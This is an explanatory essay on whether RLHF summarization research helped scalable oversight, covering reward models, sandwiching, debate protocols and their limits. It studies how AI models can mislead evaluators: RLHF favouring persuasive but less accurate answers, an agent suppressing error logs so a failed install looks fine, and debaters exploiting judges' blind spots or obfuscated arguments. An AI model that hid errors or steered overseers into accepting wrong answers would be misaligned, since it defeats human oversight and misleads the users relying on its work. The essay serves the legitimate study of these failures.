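# Did Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback Help People Oversee Superhuman AI?

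## What the summarization research was meant to achieve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers show people several answers, ask which is best, and train the model to produce the kind people pick, instead of writing down a rule for what makes an answer good. RLHF is now a core part of how companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In 2020, a group at OpenAI used it to teach language models, which generate text by predicting the next word, to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that people preferred the results to summaries by human writers.

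The researchers wanted to produce better summaries, but they were also worried about AI systems not doing what people want in the longer term. An invented fact in a summary of a Reddit post is easy to spot and does little harm, but a similar error by a more capable system on a more important task could be harder to notice and more dangerous.

### The oversight problem

Suppose a company wants a model that can summarize an entire sub-field of scientific research. This example comes from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), a sequel by much of the same OpenAI team. To use RLHF, the company would hire people, called labelers, to compare or rate the model's outputs. It might show each labeler two summaries of research on battery chemistry. A labeler who has never read that research can tell which summary flows better and has the clearer structure, but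 not which one leaves out the experiment that overturned the previous ten years of work, or reports a finding that nobody made. To find out, they would have to read and understand a large part of the field, and then do the same for the next pair.

The labeler will pick a summary anyway, and the company will get its data. Those data record whether the labeler approved of the output, not whether it was correct. With a Reddit post, the labeler can read the whole thing and compare the summary against it, so approval has a decent chance of tracking correctness. With the research field, the labeler can't make that comparison, so nothing ensures that approval tracks correctness.

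The company could instead measure something easier, such as how many words in the summary relate to the topic, or whether each sentence is accurate on its own. Wu and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because these measures are further from the real goal and training hard on them can have unintended consequences. The company needs a way to supervise AI on tasks that are too long or difficult for people to evaluate unaided. Researchers call this scalable oversight.

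*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a model can learn these by imitation. People can't perform a second kind of task, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result when they see it. With a third kind, people can't tell whether the result is right, because the behavior is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle. Plain RLHF suits the second kind, which doesn't include summarizing a research field.

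### How RLHF works

Stiennon and colleagues started with models pretrained on internet text and trained them to imitate the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. This gave them a passable summarizer. For RLHF, they then collected human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and applied reinforcement learning.

To compare summaries, a labeler reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. OpenAI had also tried asking for a score out of ten, which looks more informative. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that two good labelers often used the scale differently, and that scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output.

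People are too slow to judge every summary a model writes during training, so the next step replaces them with a prediction. A reward model is a second language model that takes in a post and a summary and returns a single number. The researchers train it on the comparisons by minimizing this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

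$x$ is the post, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are its two summaries. The labeler preferred $y_i$ to $y_{1-i}$, where $i$ is 0 or 1. $D$ is the set of all comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any difference in scores into a probability.

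If the reward model scores the preferred summary one point above the other, it in effect gives the labeler's choice a 73% probability, and the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training pushes the model to score the preferred summary higher. The formula assumes that the gap between two options' hidden scores determines the odds of one beating the other, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to learn from comparisons of video clips. They likened it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of who will win.

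The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The model in training, which writes the summaries, goes by the name of the policy. It writes a summary, receives a score, and changes slightly so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the scale as a million rounds of this, each with one post and one summary. The score is not quite the reward model's number. It is

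$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original imitation-trained summarizer would have written it ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning). The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely to write some summary as the original model was. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the policy loses $2.3\beta$ from its score. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the term's usual name, the KL penalty.

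The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of summary. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict human judgments. On other kinds of text, the reward model's scores become unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful writing without the penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Overoptimization means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. The penalty reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it.

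Neither formula has a term for whether the summary is true, so truth affects training only through the labelers' choices. If labelers notice invented facts and reject the summaries that contain them, the reward model can learn to score such summaries lower. But it will learn whatever else influenced their choices when they can't notice the invented facts, and the policy will train on that.

### Why summaries, and what the paper left for later

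Summarization suited the project because a good summary is hard to define but fairly easy to recognize. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues called it a rough proxy for quality. A summary can share many words with a good one and still say the opposite of what happened. Human preferences could reflect aspects of quality that ROUGE missed, and labelers could supply them quickly.

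*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* uses Reddit posts instead of the more common collection of news articles because simple copying works too well on news. Journalists put the main points first, so an article's opening three sentences already make a strong summary.

The researchers also wanted to fix a problem with their 2019 models, which had learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The models therefore scored well with labelers, even though the researchers thought many of the summaries were mediocre. For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers.

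That last check works because a researcher can read the post and tell which summary is better. If the summary were of an unfamiliar research field, the researchers would be no better able to judge it than the labelers, and agreement between the two groups would show only that they shared an impression.

Stiennon and colleagues did not claim to have solved that case. Among directions for future work, they named tasks "where humans can't easily evaluate" what a model produces, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate it. The announcement gave the example of questions whose answers "would take humans a lot of research to verify". It proposed giving evaluators tools and, where those tools used machine learning, improving them with human feedback too. The immediate aim was only to test whether human feedback could make models better at a useful task. It would be unfair to fault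 the 2020 experiments for not demonstrating oversight of superhuman systems, but it is fair to ask whether they were a step toward it, since the researchers presented them that way.

### From video clips to critiques

The summarization paper sits in the middle of a five-year sequence, much of it the work of the same few people.

- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented this as a step toward safe AI, because it spared people from having to write goals out by hand and getting them slightly wrong.
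- May 2018: Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other before a less capable judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.
- October 2018: Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. It builds up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it.
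- November 2018: Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out recursive reward modeling, in which models that have learned from human feedback help people evaluate the next, harder task.
- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to a language model, GPT-2, with the copying problem already described.
- September 2020: Stiennon and colleagues published the summarization paper.
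- 2021: Wu and colleagues extended the method to whole books through task decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to judge and then combining the results.
- June 2022: Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques, statements of a flaw in an output, and showed them to labelers. They wanted to guard against models that learn to give answers which look good to the evaluator and have systematic flaws.

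Proposals for overseeing hard tasks, such as amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, came before the language-model experiments. Ziegler and colleagues argued in 2019 that these methods all require people and models to communicate, and that people communicate complex ideas in natural language. They therefore saw training language models on human preferences as a step in that direction. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* described the aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

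Paul Christiano, who co-wrote most of these papers, has since given the same account of his motives. He expected simple RLHF to run into trouble because evaluating consequences is hard, and he was interested in remedies such as amplification. But every remedy involved learning from slow, expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical. He worked on RLHF to make research on the remedies possible and to give people a reason to do it. He originally planned to have a first prototype of amplification with language models running by about the end of 2018.

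### How to test oversight in advance

Methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors are hard to test, because nobody can tell whether the supervision worked without knowing whether the system's answers are right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, developed the idea in detail and reported a first experiment.

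The researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had been trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and internet rumor. Non-experts try to get reliable advice from the model by any means except consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experts score the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it.

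The non-experts are thus in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system. They have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way to confirm what it tells them. The experts can catch mistakes that people would otherwise discover only from the consequences. If the non-experts fail, the researchers revise the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, across many tasks, without expert correction, because there would be no experts who could correct a superhuman system.

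Bowman and colleagues loosened the rules for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

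The study had only five participants per task and 100 questions. The researchers also excluded one participant from each task for performing too well. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and beat the model's best result, whereas sandwiching requires non-experts who do worse than the model. The exclusion is defensible, but it shows how much a result of this kind depends on who counts as a non-expert. Sandwiching also always needs someone who knows the answer, so it can only approximate the case where nobody does.

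Other researchers replace the non-experts with a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from weak ones to see whether the strong model would end up better than its supervisor, which is what the title refers to. To score the outcome they defined the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{achieved} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

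"Weak" is the supervisor's own performance, "achieved" is the strong model's performance after training on the supervisor's labels, and "strong" is its performance after training on correct answers instead. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 70% with the supervisor's labels and 80% with correct answers, the gap recovered is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 10/20, or one half. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

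The measure is still in use, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it identically. It can also be applied to other kinds of oversight, with a judge's unaided accuracy in place of "weak" and a suitable ceiling in place of "strong". But because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the gap is. Going from 78% to 79% under a ceiling of 80% also recovers half the gap, though few people would care about so small a gain. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct answers, as sandwiching does. Burns and colleagues caution that today's models have read a great deal of text by competent humans, so human-level ability may be easier to draw out of them than superhuman ability would be out of a later system.

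### Three questions

The answers to three questions determine whether the summarization research helped people oversee superhuman AI, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Did the work make human judgment usable as a training signal? For this, a limited number of comparisons has to yield a reward model that improves the policy, without the policy drifting into text that scores well and reads badly. Tasks that labelers can check for themselves are enough to settle it.

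2. Did it help people judge what they could not check unaided? Approval is no evidence here. An answer needs some independent measure of correctness, and a comparison with how the same people do without help. One figure to look for is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. If a method makes evaluators surer of themselves and leaves that rate where it was, it has not helped them.

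3. Do the methods hold as the system outgrows the evaluator? A critique or a debate might help someone supervise a model slightly more capable than they are and fail with one that is far more capable, since the stronger model may also be better at making wrong answers persuasive. A single success at one size of gap says little about this. The evidence that bears on it comes from experiments that widen the gap and record what happens to the evaluator's accuracy.

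## What theory says about judging answers one cannot check

Labelers who can't check an output may approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and the reward model's score can differ from both their approval and the answer's correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives these three measures separate names. The oracle reward is what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer. Determining it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The human reward is the verdict of an ordinary evaluator with a deadline. The proxy reward is an automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually the reward model's score.

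Overoptimization comes from the gap between the proxy and the human verdict. Developers can narrow that gap with more comparisons, a better reward model or a stronger KL penalty. These measures don't narrow the gap between the human verdict and the correct answer, since even a perfect reward model would reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. Theory can show when this second gap does harm, though not whether the summarization research helped anyone with it. It can also show what would have to be true for the proposed remedies to help people judge answers they couldn't check unaided, and to keep helping as systems become more capable than the people judging them.

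### How training can favor the less accurate model

Take an evaluator who accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose that a policy's answers are right with probability $p$, and that the evaluator accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, so that $b$ is the false positive rate. The policy's approval is then

$$\text{approval} = pa + (1-p)b = b + p(a-b)$$

The right-hand form shows how much approval the policy gains from accuracy. If the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 percentage points of approval. If the evaluator accepts 90% of both, extra accuracy does not raise approval.

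The table compares two imaginary policies, one that gives plain answers and one that is slightly less accurate but more persuasive. All the figures are made up.

| Policy | Right ($p$) | Right answers accepted ($a$) | Wrong answers accepted ($b$) | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, evaluator unaided | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.660 |
| Persuasive, evaluator unaided | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.776 |
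| Plain, evaluator has help | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.600 |
| Persuasive, evaluator has help | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.596 |

With an unaided evaluator, training favors the persuasive policy, even though it is wrong more often. It would still tie with the plain policy if its false positive rate fell to about 0.34. A four-point rise in that rate over the plain policy's, plus slightly more approval of its right answers, is therefore enough to offset a five-point loss in accuracy. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because training only has to make high-scoring answers more likely.

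Help in spotting errors narrowly reverses the order of the two policies. If the help had left the persuasive policy's false positive rate at 0.21 instead of 0.20, that policy would still have won. Help also lowers approval of both policies, so a company that tracked only approval would consider it a setback. The false positive rate that matters is the rate for the outputs that training will eventually produce, which may be harder to judge than the outputs the company has today.

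RLHF normally uses comparisons rather than accept-or-reject verdicts, but a labeler who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will misrank them for the same reason. Wen and colleagues tested for this effect with real evaluators and found that approval rose while correctness barely changed.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The formula takes the evaluator's mistakes as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives them from the fact that the evaluator doesn't see everything the model did. In its main example, an AI agent has to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards, and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error.

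Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user must also track down the problem. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure, they will value it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore improves the apparent result of a failure from −5 to −0.6, while the real result worsens from −5 to −6. The agent benefits from hiding the error unless the evaluator puts the chance of a concealed failure at 5/6 or higher.

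Suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and the agent can turn on detailed logging that the user would prefer not to read. If the evaluator tends to assume the agent did nothing when it sees no message, training can favor the long log.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing the true value of what happened with the value the evaluator infers. Overestimation error is how much the evaluator's figure is too high, and underestimation error is how much it is too low. Each is zero otherwise. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving to their advisor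 that they worked hard last week, leaving no time to plan the next one.

Their main theorem concerns a policy that is the best one by the evaluator's lights but isn't truly the best. Compared with a truly best policy that looks less good to the evaluator, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of policy $\pi$, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average apparent value, and $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$ for the average over- and underestimation errors. By definition,

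$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The policy that only looks best has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the policy that is best, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, that comparison data is unlimited, and that evaluators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic, since real people are less consistent. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the policy in advance, because an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves could value it correctly without looking at anything.

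A reward model can be designed to account for what the evaluator cannot see. The researchers tested this approach in four simulated settings with a synthetic evaluator. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck, while standard RLHF found it in none. In the fourth setting, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reflect only an average of how much they value the two cases, and no number of comparisons can separate the two values. To fix this, the evaluator has to see more or get help from something that does.

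### Splitting the task into parts a person can judge

Amplification and recursive reward modeling provide that help with AI assistants. In amplification, a person divides a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model to answer harder questions. To assess a summary of battery research, the person might ask one copy which experiments changed the field's view of a material, and other copies whether the summary reports each of those experiments correctly.

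Recursive reward modeling applies the same idea to evaluation. Developers use ordinary RLHF to train helpers for tasks that people can judge, such as finding the passage in a paper that supports a claim. Labelers then use the helpers to compare outputs that they couldn't compare alone. A model trained on these comparisons can become a helper for the next task.

Both methods assume that someone can judge the parts without understanding the whole, and that small mistakes don't accumulate. If a conclusion needs 100 subanswers to be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 100 will be right only about 37% of the time. Each round's model also helps to supervise the next, so a mistake that gets through can spread to later rounds.

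People may also be worse at judging parts of an argument than the theory requires. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that neither recursive reward modeling nor debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if five helpers confirm a claim about battery lifetimes because they all relied on the same faulty dataset, the evaluator has in effect one confirmation rather than five.

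### What a perfect debate could settle

In debate, an opponent has the job of finding the weak part of an answer. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model made the most true and useful statements, and that model wins while the other loses. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears none of the many other things that could be said about Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters always choose their strongest point, the one line of argument they pursue is evidence about how the others would have gone.

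Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers a way to measure how much a debate between Alice and Bob could help a judge. If the judge is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, it can solve the problems in the class P on its own. Given proposed solutions to check, it can handle the problems in NP. With one statement $x$ from Alice and one reply $y$ from Bob, the answer is yes if there is an $x$ such that the judge accepts for every $y$. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes.

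Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. The judge asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 below 50, which is true, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are actually 10. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits that range too, and at least one of her new figures must again be false. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13 without having counted any primes. For the primes below a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

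The judge may not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation made of $s$ logical operations, the judge can decide after inspecting $\log(s) + 3$ bits of the debate. For a million operations that is about 23 bits, so human time is not the limit in this model.

Irving and colleagues present all of this as an analogy, and they don't expect trained models to reach PSPACE. In the proof, Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, and the judge never makes a mistake about the last, simple question. Neither assumption would hold in practice, and later work has mostly studied what happens without them.

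### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the example of the primes below a trillion, Bob may be certain that Alice's total is wrong, perhaps because he has seen the right figure in a published table. But to win he has to say which half contains the error, and the table gives only the total. If he can't count the primes among half a trillion numbers, he has to guess, and guess again at every split. If there is a single false figure, his chance of following it all the way down is about one in a trillion. Alice only has to make up numbers that add up, which she can do without knowing where the error is.

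The obfuscated arguments problem came out of OpenAI's work on debate. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues describe a project in the second half of 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators didn't know. Two of the four main researchers, Christiano and Long Ouyang, also worked on the summarization paper. In 2020 Barnes, another of the four, pointed out that a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that an equally capable opponent can't easily refute. This is a serious objection because it contradicts the claim that refuting is easier than lying in the very cases where the judge most needs debate.

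Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by requiring a step-by-step procedure for reaching the answer that the debaters can carry out themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for procedures that rely on uncertain human judgments. At each step, one debater, Alice, states the probability that the result is a yes. The other, Bob, can accept her figure or stop the debate and dispute it. If he disputes it, the judge collects repeated human judgments of that one step and compares their average with Alice's figure. Bob can find any false step because he can work out every step.

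However, the method covers far fewer problems than the original proposal. It doesn't cover the prime count if the debaters can't do the counting. Small errors in the probabilities also must not change the final result much. Even when the constant that measures this sensitivity is 1, the proof requires roughly 20 million human judgments of the disputed step. Theorists seldom try to make such numbers small, so this isn't an estimate of how many judgments would be needed in practice, but it does show that a guarantee of this kind is far from a procedure anyone could run.

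*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) no longer requires Bob to name the false part. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true, and Alice then has to pick an estimate to contest. If one subclaim in a hundred is false and nobody knows which, Bob can rate them all at 99%, and Alice won't know which estimate to contest. This works only if the breakdown into subclaims is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion.

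Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate stability with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66, or about one in four, don't support it. If Bob examines ten of the 66 at random, he has about a 95% chance of finding one that doesn't. If Alice instead says 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to examine all 50. In the protocol Li and colleagues propose, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to such errors, and Alice loses if he can demonstrate it.

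The savings are large when the debate goes down several levels. With five levels of 99 subclaims each, there are more than nine billion paths to check. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim at every level, he'll reach the bottom about once in 1,024 attempts. The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate, because its guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average, and because Bob's honest strategy works against anything Alice does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on the same problems.

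The restriction to stable arguments is easy to accept for a claim about the balance of published evidence, and Li and colleagues reasonably point out that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many fuzzy judgments all being right. But in plenty of important work, such as a proof or a computer program with no safety checks, one false step can ruin the result. If all 100 steps must hold and one is false, Bob has a one in a hundred chance of picking it at random, and over several levels the advantage over checking everything disappears.

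### Judges who go wrong in the same places

These theorems all treat the human as an oracle, so their answer to the final, simple question counts as right. Random errors do limited damage because the judge can ask again. Systematic errors are harder to correct, since asking again gives the same wrong answer.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to relax the assumption by supposing that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only if she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

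How often people are wrong depends on which questions they are asked. They might be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters who train to win have a reason to steer toward strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and people could be wrong about most of those. In the comments on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions that have no independent source of right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers, and that otherwise developers could allow for more and more error until the system stops being useful, then back off a little. The safety margin would then depend on how much error developers can allow for while keeping the system useful, and they would still not know how often people are wrong.

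Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that the main objection to debate is that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots, and suggests juries as a partial remedy. Whether a jury helps depends on the question. If each juror has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only about 10% of the time. But on a question that misleads most people, so that each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. If debaters looked for such questions, a jury would be wrong more often than a single juror.

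Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the point in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they predict that larger panels won't help when the members share a bias, and argue that the worst claim debaters can reach is what counts, not the average one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

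A judge can also reach the right verdict and still be misled. There are usually many true arguments for a correct answer, and the rules of debate don't determine which of them a debater uses. In a debate over whether a drug trial was sound, a debater could defend the right answer using only evidence that makes one manufacturer look good. Holland and colleagues study this problem in doubly-efficient debate, where the judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities given by the debater Alice. She can shift every probability slightly in the same direction without losing. Each round then reveals only a little about whatever she is hinting at, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial fix is to have the cross-examiner look for errors that persist across rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

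Even a protocol without these weaknesses would be only one part of an argument that a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The argument requires that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that people use it only where occasional errors do little harm. The theorems about debate mainly concern the second requirement.

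### Is checking easier than producing?

RLHF, recursive reward modeling and debate all depend on judging being easier than doing. A novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, without understanding the moves. Checking that two large matrices (tables of numbers) multiply to give a third takes much less computation than multiplying them. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. A test devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds instead multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes about three million. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so ten repetitions catch it with a probability above 99.9%. People seem to have a similar advantage with arguments. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who found that people tend to evaluate other people's arguments better than their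 own.

These examples all have a check with a known chance of exposing an error. Most written work has no such check. A person can quickly confirm a flaw in a summary once somebody has pointed it out, but confirming that there are no flaws can mean reading everything the summary covers. In complexity theory, too, a problem can have short proofs for its yes answers without having short proofs for its no answers. Critiques and debate are meant to exploit this asymmetry by having a model find the flaw, so that the person only has to confirm it. Both depend on the assumption, which *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* makes explicit, that for every bad argument there is an explanation of why it is bad. A model also has to be able to find that explanation, and a person has to be able to follow it. A model trained only to argue against answers might learn to produce convincing objections to good ones.

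Human checkers also get tired and make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues worked out how this affects a long review. Suppose a false claim survives each check half the time, and a true claim survives 98% of the time because the person occasionally slips. After five checks, a false claim has a 3% chance of acceptance and a true one 90%. After ten, the chances are 0.1% and 82%, and after twenty the review rejects a third of all true claims. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which small checks still work better than a single large one because they are enough easier to carry out. Applying those conditions requires knowing the error rates, which nobody knows for a summary of battery research. Help can also make judgments worse. In a fact-checking study that they cite, explanations written by language models made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers when the explanations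 were convincing.

Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the task. It is easier when a mistake leaves a trace that the checker can recognize, but some mistakes leave none in the finished work. Li and colleagues mention an AI agent that does social science research, calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups of people, and builds its paper around the most surprising one. If it ran 200 such tests on data with no real effects, at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would look significant by chance. Every number in the paper could be correct, and a checker would need the record of the other 199 tests to find the problem. A labeler who sees only the paper lacks that record, much like the user with the silent installation log.

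## Experiments in which labelers could read the whole text

Labelers in OpenAI's 2020 experiments could read a whole Reddit post before judging a summary of it. This makes the experiments a good test of the first of the three questions, whether human judgment is usable as a training signal, but they have little bearing on the other two. The 2019 work that preceded them also shows that labelers who can check an answer don't always do it properly.

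### Labelers who preferred copies

Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarize Reddit posts and another to summarize news articles, each on 60,000 judgments in which a labeler picked the best of four summaries. Labelers then preferred the Reddit model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, and the news model's 84% of the time. The researchers found this worrying because the Reddit model copied whole sentences 71% of the time and the news model 98%. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

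Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for models that had only imitated human-written summaries. The labelers' choices were therefore informative about accuracy. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't think accuracy explained why labelers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They concluded that the labelers were evaluating something other than the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

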